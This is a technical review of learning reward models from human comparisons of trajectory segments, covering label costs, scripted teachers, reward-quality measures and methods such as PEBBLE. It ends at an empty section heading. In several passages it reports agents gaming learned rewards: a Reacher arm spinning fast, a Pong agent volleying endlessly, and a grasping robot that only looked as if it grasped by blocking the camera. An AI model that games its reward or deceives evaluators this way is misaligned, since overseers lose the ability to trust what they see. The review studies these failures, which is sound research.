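# Learning reward models from fewer human comparisons of trajectory segments, and what it costs in reward quality

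## How comparisons become a reward, and why human answers run short

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a simulated robot or plays a video game, improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Games have a score that can serve as the reward. Most things people would like a robot to do, such as scrambling an egg, have no such score, and a hand-written reward often produces an agent that earns plenty of reward without doing what its designers wanted.

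Preference-based reinforcement learning learns the reward from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program then uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each step a number, so that the preferred clips get higher totals. The agent trains on those numbers. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, which helps when the robot's body is nothing like a human one. Earlier researchers had tried versions of this on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and many later studies start from its method. A closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard step in training chatbots.

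### The training loop

A trajectory is an agent's sequence of observations and actions, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. A comparison is one question about two segments, and the answer is its label. Christiano and colleagues showed people segments of one to two seconds. Their contractors could choose either segment, call a tie, or click "can't tell". Pairs marked "can't tell" were left out of the dataset.

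Training starts from a random policy, so the earliest clips mostly show flailing. Several processes then run in parallel. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the reward predicted by the current reward model. Another process draws pairs of segments from those trajectories and sends them to a person. As the labels come in, the program refits the reward model, and the policy trains on the new version. Some implementations run these steps in turn instead. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) cycled through collecting trajectories, asking for preferences, fitting the reward and training the policy. In both arrangements the reward keeps changing as the policy trains, and Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that can handle this.

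### From a choice to a number

The link between a person's choice and a per-step reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards over each segment. The model then assumes that the log-odds of a person preferring segment A to segment B equal the difference between the two totals. Written out, with r̂ for the reward model, o for an observation and a for an action, the probability is

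$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^A,a_t^A)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^A,a_t^A)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^B,a_t^B)}$$

Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win.

To fit the reward model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the answers people gave:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

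Here μ records the label. A clear preference for A sets μ_A to 1 and μ_B to 0, and a tie sets both to one half.

Suppose the reward model gives segment A a total of 2.0 and segment B a total of 1.0. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person prefers A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they prefer B. When the person prefers B, training moves the two totals closer together, and if B keeps being preferred, its total rises above A's.

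The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' totals. Since the segments have the same length, adding five to the reward of every step would not change any prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, which the plain formula treats as nearly impossible. This assumption lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71. *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for carrying preferences over from stored data to live training, still uses the same sums over segments, Bradley-Terry formula and cross-entropy loss.

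### Why the answers run short

A policy needs a reward at every step. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey of ways people can help an agent learn, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) put the number of samples a video-game agent needs in the millions. Christiano and colleagues ran their Atari agents for 50 million time steps. At three seconds per step, a person would need more than four and a half years of nonstop work to score them all by hand.

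The reward model makes the problem tractable because a program can evaluate it as often as needed, but the model has to be learned from human comparisons. The 2017 contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over an average comparison, so an hour of unbroken work yields 720 to 1,200 labels. An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, which limits the hour's labels to 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, roughly the capacity of a single text message. An answer carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. It carries 0.84 of a bit when the odds are 73 to 27, as in the example above, and 0.08 of a bit when they are 99 to 1.

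That fraction of a bit is spread over many steps. Segments in the 2017 robotics tasks lasted 15 to 60 time steps, so one comparison covered 30 to 120. The label doesn't identify which of those steps mattered. Fitting the reward model pushes the predicted reward up equally at every step of the preferred segment and down equally at every step of the other. The model can distinguish a decisive step from those around it only if similar steps appear in other comparisons, alongside different ones. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a weakness of the standard method, because the reward model learns from whole segments but the policy uses it one step at a time, which distorts the credit given to individual actions. They train the policy on whole segments instead, and report better results on simulated manipulation and locomotion.

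Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Past a certain length, viewing time increased linearly with clip length, and they chose roughly the shortest clips for which this was true.

People also can't provide all their answers before training starts. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no early clip contained, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. When the 2017 team gathered all the labels at the beginning, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the game's objective, and the policy optimised that part. Some labels therefore have to be collected during training, on the policy's new behaviour.

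### What a label costs a person

Most papers measure human effort by the number of comparisons, which is easy to count, and give each method a label budget, the total number it may request. But people's effort also depends on how many segments they watch, how long they take and how hard they have to think, and a method can reduce one of these while increasing another. For example, one person may supply 45 pairwise judgements by watching 90 segments in 45 separate pairs, while another supplies the same number by ranking only ten segments from best to worst, since a ranking of ten implies 45 pairs.

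Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a method can save people time while demanding more effort. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs of clips and 21 minutes using an interface that let them compare whole groups. One judgement about two groups yielded several pairwise labels. In the same time, participants produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, and a slightly smaller share of them contradicted the true reward (10.8% against 12.8%). But participants found the group interface harder to use, and one who did well with both called it "more cognitively demanding". The 21-minute sessions don't show whether people could keep this up for a whole afternoon.

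The 3-to-5-second answer time depends on brief clips, simple instructions and able-bodied contractors. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis to compare ways an assistive robot might behave, such as how fast it moves and how near it comes. Covering every pair required 153 comparisons, but the participants completed about 41 before a 30-minute cut-off, or one every 44 seconds, and the researchers report severe fatigue. The same people described what they wanted in their own words in a little over six minutes, and rated that as less of a burden. The figures do not transfer directly, because the participants compared robot settings and there was no reward model to fit, but they show that a label count can badly understate the burden on the person answering.

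Researchers usually measure effort with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental demand, physical demand and frustration. Answering comparisons can rate as less demanding, depending on the alternative. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference queries rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, against 31.7 for people who taught a robot by moving its arm, and there was no sign that the queries were more mentally demanding. The ratings for moving the arm came from an earlier study with different participants, so the two sets of ratings are only loosely comparable.

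Effort also matters because tired people may give different answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people a particular way of judging segments and have them apply it in an unfamiliar setting. The attempt failed, and participants reported trouble focusing. The researchers suspect mental overload, though their evidence is a survey taken afterward. A single choice between two clips is about as easy as a task can be, but *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that each choice gives the program little information, so it may need a great many of them.

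### How good is the reward?

Using fewer labels is useful only if the reward model remains good, which researchers can check in several ways. They can measure its accuracy, which is how often it predicts the answers to comparisons held out of training. When a true reward exists, they can also measure how close the learned reward is to it, or train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return (total reward over a trajectory) under the true one.

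Accuracy on unseen preferences is the easiest check to run on a reward model and probably the most misleading. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted a reward model for Reacher, a task where a simulated arm has to touch a target. They trained it on 52,326 preferences, all computed from the task's true reward, and it predicted unseen ones with 96.6% accuracy. A policy trained on the learned reward reached the target 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward. The first policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward scored this far above reaching the target (45.0 against 3.4), so a failure of the policy's learning algorithm can't explain the result.

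The problem was that the test comparisons came from the same pool of behaviour as the training comparisons. Within that pool, features such as joint speed happened to correlate with success, so a reward model that relied on them could still predict nearly every comparison correctly. When the policy was trained to maximise the learned reward, it found high-scoring behaviour that no comparison had covered. In a feeding task from the same study, most of the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned that a smaller signed distance was better, when it should have learned the absolute distance, so the robot carried the spoon towards the mouth and then on behind the head.

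Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that the choice of outputs used to test accuracy matters a lot, because reward models that were accurate on a standard dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own outputs trained policies poorly.

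Closeness to the true reward avoids some of this, but it needs a careful definition, since two reward functions can look different and still lead to the same behaviour. The best policy stays the same if every reward is doubled, or if the rewards change through potential shaping, in which the agent gets a bonus for entering a promising state and loses it on leaving. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC, which removes the effect of shaping and then uses the correlation between what is left of the two rewards, over a chosen distribution of possible transitions. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. A small distance guarantees that the best policy for one reward also does well under the other, provided the chosen transitions include the ones those policies make. A large distance doesn't necessarily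 mean the policy will do badly, because in some environments a badly wrong reward does no harm. Other papers use a simpler correlation, as *CRED* (2026) does in a study where 25 people answered six queries per task.

The true return of the trained policy is the measure closest to what people ultimately want, but it can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward model that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A and earns the highest true return. If A is blocked, however, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. Conversely, a good reward can look bad because the learning algorithm failed to optimise it.

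McKinney and colleagues found something similar in practice. They froze the final reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of questions while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new one worse. They hypothesize that an expert policy fills the dataset with clips of good running, so the reward model never learns to guide a new policy that can barely stand. This matters only if the reward model will be reused to train other policies.

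### What it means to converge

Papers on this subject often state that a method converges, which can mean two things. It can mean that the reward estimate has stabilized, so that more labels hardly change it, or that the policy reaches the same return as if it had been trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the second, with a policy that gets nearly as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

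Neither claim implies the other. The Reacher model had plenty of labels and predicted new answers about as well as old ones, as a settled estimate would, but its policy was useless. The agent that learned A, C, B had a wrong reward and a perfect return. Theorists often prove results about the policy. For example, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) bounds both the quality of the final policy and the regret, which is the return an agent loses while its behavior is not yet optimal. Statisticians have separate results on how fast the error in the reward estimate shrinks with the number of labels.

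### Scripted teachers

Many experiments in this field replace human labellers with a scripted teacher, a program with access to the task's true reward. It adds up that reward over each of the two segments and picks the segment with the larger total. Its answers are free, instant and consistent, so a researcher can repeat an experiment over dozens of random seeds and label budgets, which would be too expensive with paid labellers. Having the true reward also makes it easy to measure the trained policy's return.

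A scripted teacher leaves out most of what makes human labels difficult. It has no limits on time or patience, so experiments that use one can show a saving in comparisons but give little evidence of a saving in time or effort. It also has access to information that people cannot see. The standard simulated robotics tasks penalise large torques, which do not show on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from the reward.

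*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, tries to make the program answer more like a person. Its simulated teachers can answer with random noise, give more weight to the end of a segment, or flip a fixed share of their answers. *RIME* (2024) describes other variants that call a tie when the segments' total rewards are close, or skip the question when neither segment contains much reward. These variants are guesses about how people fail, and each still starts from the true reward and then makes the answer less accurate.

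People's answers may instead depend on what they think the agent can do, a possibility that *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines. Shown the first few steps of a risky route and of a safe one, a person who believes the agent is skilled may prefer the risky route, which is the wrong answer if the agent is clumsy. A program that only adds up the rewards over the clip doesn't take such beliefs into account.

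Studies comparing human and scripted teachers support this worry. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that the two often disagreed, and that on some easy tasks the older methods did better with the scripted teacher, so a test using only scripted answers would overstate how well those methods work with people. The bias can go either way, since in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) one of the methods did much worse with the scripted teacher than with people.

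*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human labels against the true reward in two datasets where a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper treats this as noise, but random errors alone should not push the rate much above 50%, so some of the disagreement is probably systematic. If it is, a policy that did exactly what those labellers wanted would score badly on the true return.

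## The 2017 baseline of 700 to 5,500 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues asked people for 700 comparisons on each simulated robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game. This was many more than earlier methods had needed, but it became a baseline for later attempts to use fewer labels.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had the agent show an expert one whole trajectory at a time and ask whether it was better than the best one so far. They tried this on two small problems, getting a car up a hill and choosing drug doses in a simulated cancer treatment. After about 15 answers, the agent matched a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) needed two answers on average to balance a pole on a cart and 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright, with trajectories of up to 30,000 steps.

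Both methods needed so few answers because they assumed that the expert's judgement was a weighted sum of a modest number of features, nine in the case of the pole. A single answer can rule out a large share of the possible weights. The 2017 team wanted to learn rewards for robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and for games where the input was the screen. They used neural networks without hand-made features, and such networks take far more data to fit.

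Christiano and colleagues could collect more comparisons because each one was much quicker to answer. They estimate that they collected about 100 times as many as Akrour's team while using less than ten times as much human time, so total human time rose but time per comparison fell. The conference version of their paper estimates that comparing whole trajectories would take about ten times as long per answer. Both figures are rough, because nearly all of the earlier experiments used a program in place of the expert and nobody had timed a person. The 2014 paper by Akrour's team also lists long demonstrations as a weakness of the 2012 method, because an expert who has to sit through them is more likely to rank them wrongly.

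### How the system spent its labels

The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds and the Atari clips 1.7 seconds. The reward model was an ensemble of three neural networks, each fitted to its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. The program rescaled the three outputs and averaged them. A network may memorise its training data when there are only a few hundred labels, so the program also held back about 37% of the data for each network. If a network did much better on its training labels than on the ones held back, the program strengthened a penalty on large weights.

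The program also used the ensemble to select which pairs of clips people compared. For each pair it showed, it drew ten candidates from the agent's latest behaviour. Each network predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the program kept the candidates on which the three predictions varied most. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would put a pair near the top of the list, while three predictions of 0.5 would put it at the bottom, even though each network gave both clips an equal chance of being preferred. The team called this a crude approximation to measuring how useful a person's answer would be, which they would have preferred to do.

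The program asked most often at the beginning. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons (175 of the 700) came from the random policy before training started. After T steps of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

$$\frac{2\times 10^6}{T+2\times 10^6}$$

so it had halved by 2 million steps and fallen to a quarter by 6 million. Atari began with 500 comparisons and used a slower decline, with 5 million in place of 2 million. This schedule was a compromise between having a usable reward early and saving some labels for later. On Atari the program trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, to stop the old ones from swamping the new. With real contractors the schedule was approximate, because they worked at uneven speeds.

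The team also removed other sources of information about the task. In the standard robot simulations, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent could infer from the ending that falling is bad. The team replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

The people answering got more help. Contractors were supposed to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, and they had written rules for every task. For Reacher, the simulated arm, they were told that being near the target for part of the clip and far away for the rest was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout, which is a fairly precise description of a reward function. The benchmark experiments therefore mostly tested whether people could apply a stated criterion to short clips, which is easier than working out what they want.

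### Simulated robots

The team trained agents on eight robot tasks, including a simple pendulum for comparison with older work. They used 700 human comparisons and, in separate runs, 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons answered by a script. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less stable.

Depending on the task, 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 to 700 perfect labels generated by a program. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels worked better than the program's. The instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for an agent still learning to walk. The true reward had a similar bonus, but it helped less.

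The human results are weaker evidence than the scripted ones because each human curve is a single run, while each scripted curve averages five. One of the paper's authors supplied the answers for Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, and a contractor on Hopper departed from the usual labelling schedule. I trust the general finding that people came fairly close to the scripted teacher more than I trust the efficiency figure for any particular task.

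With 1,400 scripted labels, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to give credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, so the agent was rewarded earlier. In the conference version, they add that the scale of the rewards or a bonus for exploration might also explain the result. One conference reviewer found the main explanation unsatisfying, since the scripted labels contain strictly less information than the rewards they come from. Another reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The published results don't show this, because they include only the return of the trained policy.

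### Atari

The seven Atari games were harder. The 5,500 human comparisons covered 275,000 steps of play, about half a percent of the 50 million steps in a run. With 3,300 scripted labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it.

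On most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. At that rate, 5,500 human labels are about as useful as 3,300 scripted ones. The team suggests three possible reasons: contractors made mistakes, different contractors on the same run disagreed, and bursts of labelling concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. Only the first is really about human judgement, and organising the labelling better might fix much of the other two.

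Qbert was the clear failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, while avoiding enemies and the edge. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level. It eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning when trained on scripted labels, so the game was learnable from comparisons of short clips. The team suspects that people found these clips hard to follow, whereas a program can add up the points in a clip however confusing it looks. More human labels of the same kind might not have helped much.

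In the driving game Enduro, however, the agent trained on people's labels beat the same learning algorithm trained on the true score. The agent scores by overtaking other cars, which it rarely manages through random exploration, so the true score gives it almost no reward to learn from. People tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and their labels gave the agent a signal it could learn from.

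### Behaviour with no score

In the best-known result, the team used 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time to teach Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy meanwhile went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip worked but was less elegant. They used 800 comparisons to teach Half-Cheetah to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars.

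These demonstrations are closer to the method's intended use than the benchmarks are, because nobody had a reward function for them, but they are weaker evidence about label counts. The authors gave the answers themselves and, with no true reward to measure against, judged success by watching videos. Videos can mislead, and even 900 answers can still teach the wrong reward if the person giving them can't see what matters. In one OpenAI example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

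### Taking the system apart

The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. These tests used 700 scripted labels for the robot tasks and about 5,500 for Atari.

Selecting pairs on which the networks' predictions differed was meant to save labels, but choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks. A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the selection step because it did no better than random choice and slowed the program down. Later researchers have tested other versions of the idea, with mixed results.

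Another test used a single reward network. Selecting questions by disagreement requires more than one network, so this test selected them at random. Its results should be compared with those for three networks with random questions, to separate the effect of losing averaging from that of losing question selection.

The team also fitted the reward model to the exact total reward of each clip, as if the teacher could give a perfect score. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons. The size of the rewards varied a great deal, which made them hard to predict, and predicting only which clip is better reduces this difficulty. On Atari, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

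The worst failures, including the agent mentioned earlier that played endless Pong rallies, came from collecting all the labels at the start. A random policy misses most balls, so the early clips presumably contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. A reward model trained on these clips can learn that letting the ball past is bad, but it has little chance to learn that getting the ball past the opponent is good. Once the policy can return every ball, the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the model can then overestimate the reward, and the agent learns to seek out whatever is overrated. In this case, the agent learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

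The reward model went wrong only after the policy had improved, when people were no longer comparing clips. The agent had about 5,000 labels, far more than the robots needed, so the problem wasn't a shortage of labels. The reward model might have looked accurate on a test with other early clips, since it could be right about nearly all of them. A few labels on long rallies might have helped more than thousands of extra labels on missed balls.

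### Why the clips lasted one to two seconds

In the last of these tests, the team cut the robot clips to a single time step. Performance dropped a lot, and they concluded that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. A scripted teacher gave the answers, so human confusion did not cause the drop. For the same number of comparisons, single steps give the reward model far less behaviour to learn from than clips of 15 to 60 steps.

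Longer clips give the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, because the human still makes a single choice, however many steps it covers. Doubling the length of a clip therefore provides less than twice as much information.

Whether a longer clip is worthwhile depends on how long people take to judge it. As an illustration, if someone needs three seconds to work out what is going on, whatever the clip's length, then lengthening it from a tenth of a second to one second adds little time and makes the answer much more useful. For long clips, viewing takes up most of the time, so doubling the length nearly doubles the time per answer but less than doubles the benefit. The best length is therefore near the point where viewing starts to take up most of the time, which matches the team's rule mentioned earlier. In early experiments, shortening clips below one or two seconds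 saved people hardly any time.

The rule is based on human time, so a researcher counting only comparisons would choose longer clips. The clip length it gives also varies by task. In Qbert, 1.7 seconds may have been too short, though the team didn't test longer clips there.

Later work supports the trade-off without settling on a length. *SP3O* (2026) analyses a teacher who can watch N steps in total, which allows N/(2L) comparisons of clips of length L. If L is very small, the teacher has to guess the outcome from a few steps, and collecting more answers doesn't remove that error. If L is large, there are few comparisons and the estimate becomes noisy. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which had people rate clips, limited them to 200 steps for one task because 50 were too few to judge the behaviour and much longer clips make the reward harder to learn. *Models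 of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tried lengths from 1 to 20 steps with scripted answers. Longer segments helped in several conditions, sometimes only slightly, and made no difference in another.

### Were further savings worth having?

Christiano and colleagues end the longer version of their paper by arguing that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as the human feedback. They estimated that an Atari run took a day on a machine rented for $700 a month, which cost about $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage.

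The run costs $61 in total, of which $36 is for labels. Halving the labels therefore saves $18, or 30%, and a method that needed no labels would still cost $25. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 5,000 answers take about four to seven hours, which is reasonable.

But the conclusion depends on cheap raters and a quick task. The estimate assumes that anyone can do the job after a few minutes' preparation, and it leaves out the cost of recruiting people, checking their work and paying them while they wait for clips. If the task needed a specialist at, say, $100 an hour, the same five hours would cost $500, or 20 times as much as the computing. Slower judgements would also raise the cost. The participants with paralysis described earlier took 44 seconds per comparison. At that speed, 5,000 answers, more than anyone could reasonably ask of them, would take 61 hours and cost over $440 even at the minimum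 wage.

The $25 figure also holds only for a successful run in simulation. The backflip needed 70 hours of experience, which is cheap to simulate but would be expensive to collect on a physical robot. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes an independent attempt to rebuild the 2017 system, which cost about $850 in computing over eight months. A single Pong run cost only about $5, but many runs failed, and settings that had worked once succeeded in only one of three repeats. This offers some support for the view that computing was a large part of the cost, at least for researchers who debug with scripted answers. Researchers who use human labels would also have to pay for new ones on each run, because each agent produces its own behaviour to judge.

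The 2017 team doesn't seem to have been fully convinced. The conference version leaves out both the claim and the calculation. Leike and colleagues wrote that several hundred to several thousand pairs would have to come down for real-world problems, and OpenAI said it would keep working on reducing the feedback needed. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues, including three members of the 2017 team, called preferences an inefficient way to get information from people. They gave the agent demonstrations of each game before it learned from comparisons. On Qbert, with a scripted teacher, an agent that had seen demonstrations did better with 1,100 labels than an agent without demonstrations did with 6,800.

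## Preparing the agent before the first question

The Qbert result suggests that people's answers are more useful if the agent has learned something before the questions start. Otherwise the first clips come from a random policy, and a person choosing between two clips of a robot twitching on the floor may call a tie, click "can't tell" or guess. In 2017, a quarter of the 700 comparisons on each robot task showed such behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage. Random exploration reaches few kinds of state, so the clips resemble one another and a person can't convey much by choosing between them.

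Researchers have tried several ways of preparing the agent. Each needs fewer human labels but requires something else, such as more computing, an expert's demonstrations or data from other tasks.

### Exploring before there is a reward

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, before anyone answered a question. During this phase, the program rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. For each state s, it searches the agent's stored experience for the k-th nearest state, written s^k, and sets the reward to

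$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

The reward is 0.69 if the k-th nearest state is 2 units away and −0.69 if it is half a unit away. As the agent keeps returning to a region, the neighbours there get closer and the reward falls, which pushes the agent elsewhere.

The formula comes from an entropy estimate, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the states. Entropy is the average of −log p(s), where p(s) is the density of visits around s. If the k-th nearest neighbour of s is at distance ρ, then a ball of radius ρ around s holds about k of the N stored states. The ball's volume grows as ρ^d in d dimensions, so the density is roughly proportional to k/(Nρ^d), and −log p(s) is roughly d log ρ plus a constant. Rewarding log ρ therefore pushes the agent towards higher entropy. The program also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation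 to keep the scale steady.

This exploration ignores the task, so a robot that will later have to walk may spend some of its ten episodes in postures that are irrelevant to walking. But its clips now differ from one another, so a person has a basis for choosing between them.

### Why old rewards cause trouble

The 2017 robot agents learned from the latest policy's behaviour and then discarded that data. On-policy algorithms like these cope well with a changing reward because they never reuse old reward values, but they need a lot of experience. Lee and colleagues argue that this also wastes human answers. People answer questions at intervals during training, so a policy that improves slowly uses up more answers on mediocre behaviour.

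PEBBLE instead uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. It keeps past experience in a replay buffer and learns from the same steps many times. SAC trains a network, Q(s, a), to predict the total future reward from taking action a in state s. For each stored step, it reduces the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the target

$$r+\gamma V(s')$$

where r is the stored reward, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state and γ is a discount slightly below one.

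The stored reward r may be out of date. Suppose an early reward model gave +1 to steps in which the robot rolls on its back, and a later one, fitted to more labels, gives −1. If 80% of the rolling steps in the buffer predate the change, then, ignoring future rewards, the squared error is smallest when Q is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The policy still favors rolling, even though the current reward model penalizes it. The error also spreads to the states that lead to rolling, because their values partly depend on it. Each refit of the reward model adds another set of inconsistent rewards to the buffer.

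PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. This requires no new human comparisons, since the reward depends only on the state and action, which the buffer already holds. It takes one pass of the reward model over the stored steps, which also overwrites the exploration rewards. The agent can therefore learn the task from steps it took before anyone had expressed a preference.

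Ibarz and colleagues had done much the same thing in 2018. Their Atari agent also learned from a replay buffer, but the buffer stored no rewards. The program computed them with the reward model when needed. Lee and colleagues brought the idea to simulated robots, combined it with exploration and measured how much it helped.

After the exploration phase, PEBBLE alternates between collecting comparisons and training the agent. On the walking and running tasks, it collected a batch every 20,000 steps, then refitted an ensemble of three reward networks and relabelled the buffer before resuming training. It chose pairs for which the predicted probability of preferring either segment was close to 50%. Later researchers have often used PEBBLE as the base for testing other ways of choosing pairs.

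### What PEBBLE saved

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated robots, Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, with budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 comparisons. For the baseline, they rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, and gave it 1,400 or 2,100 comparisons. A scripted teacher made the comparisons for both methods, and each result is an average of ten runs. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, but the baseline did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100.

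That is good evidence that PEBBLE beats this baseline, but it doesn't show why, because the two systems differ in their learning algorithm, their preparation and their choice of questions. Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to the baseline and found that it helped on Quadruped and Walker, which suggests that exploration is useful whatever the learning algorithm.

PEBBLE's label counts are no lower than those in earlier work. In 2017, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with 700 labels, while PEBBLE was reported to match SAC with 1,400. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the tasks come from different benchmarks. PEBBLE's saving is relative to Lee and colleagues' own version of the older method, not to the 700 labels used in 2017.

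The team tested PEBBLE's techniques by adding them one at a time on the Quadruped task, with 1,400 labels. Relabelling the buffer improved performance significantly, and adding exploration made learning faster and raised the final performance. The team ran this test only on Quadruped, where choosing questions carefully also helped. On Walker and Cheetah, choosing pairs at random worked as well. Quadruped is the harder robot, so every technique may have more room to help there.

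Part of the argument for exploring first is that people can't judge an agent's random flailing. This test used a scripted teacher, which can judge it, so the results show that varied clips help the reward model but not that people find them easier to compare. The benefit could well be larger with people.

### Teaching with 50 to 200 answers

Lee and colleagues also answered comparisons themselves in a smaller set of trials, watching one-second clips and spending at most an hour on each behaviour. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons, Hopper learned to do a backflip from another 50, and Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200. They could also get the variations they chose, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction, which makes it less likely that the agent found the behaviour by luck.

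The 2017 team had used 900 comparisons for their backflip, 18 times as many. At four seconds each, 50 answers would take just over three minutes. This saving is the most striking in the paper, but also one of the least controlled. The teachers had built the system and judged the result by watching videos, and neither team measured how few labels its backflip needed. An experienced teacher may also choose more consistently than a contractor following written instructions.

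Another of these trials shows a problem with measuring quality by the true reward. An agent trained on Walker's standard hand-written reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg, so a scripted teacher based on that reward could not have corrected the gait. With 200 human comparisons, the agent learned to use both legs. The people gave fewer answers than the scripted teacher did in the benchmark tests, but their answers reflected a preference for using both legs that the benchmark's reward left out.

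### A robot arm and 50,000 answers

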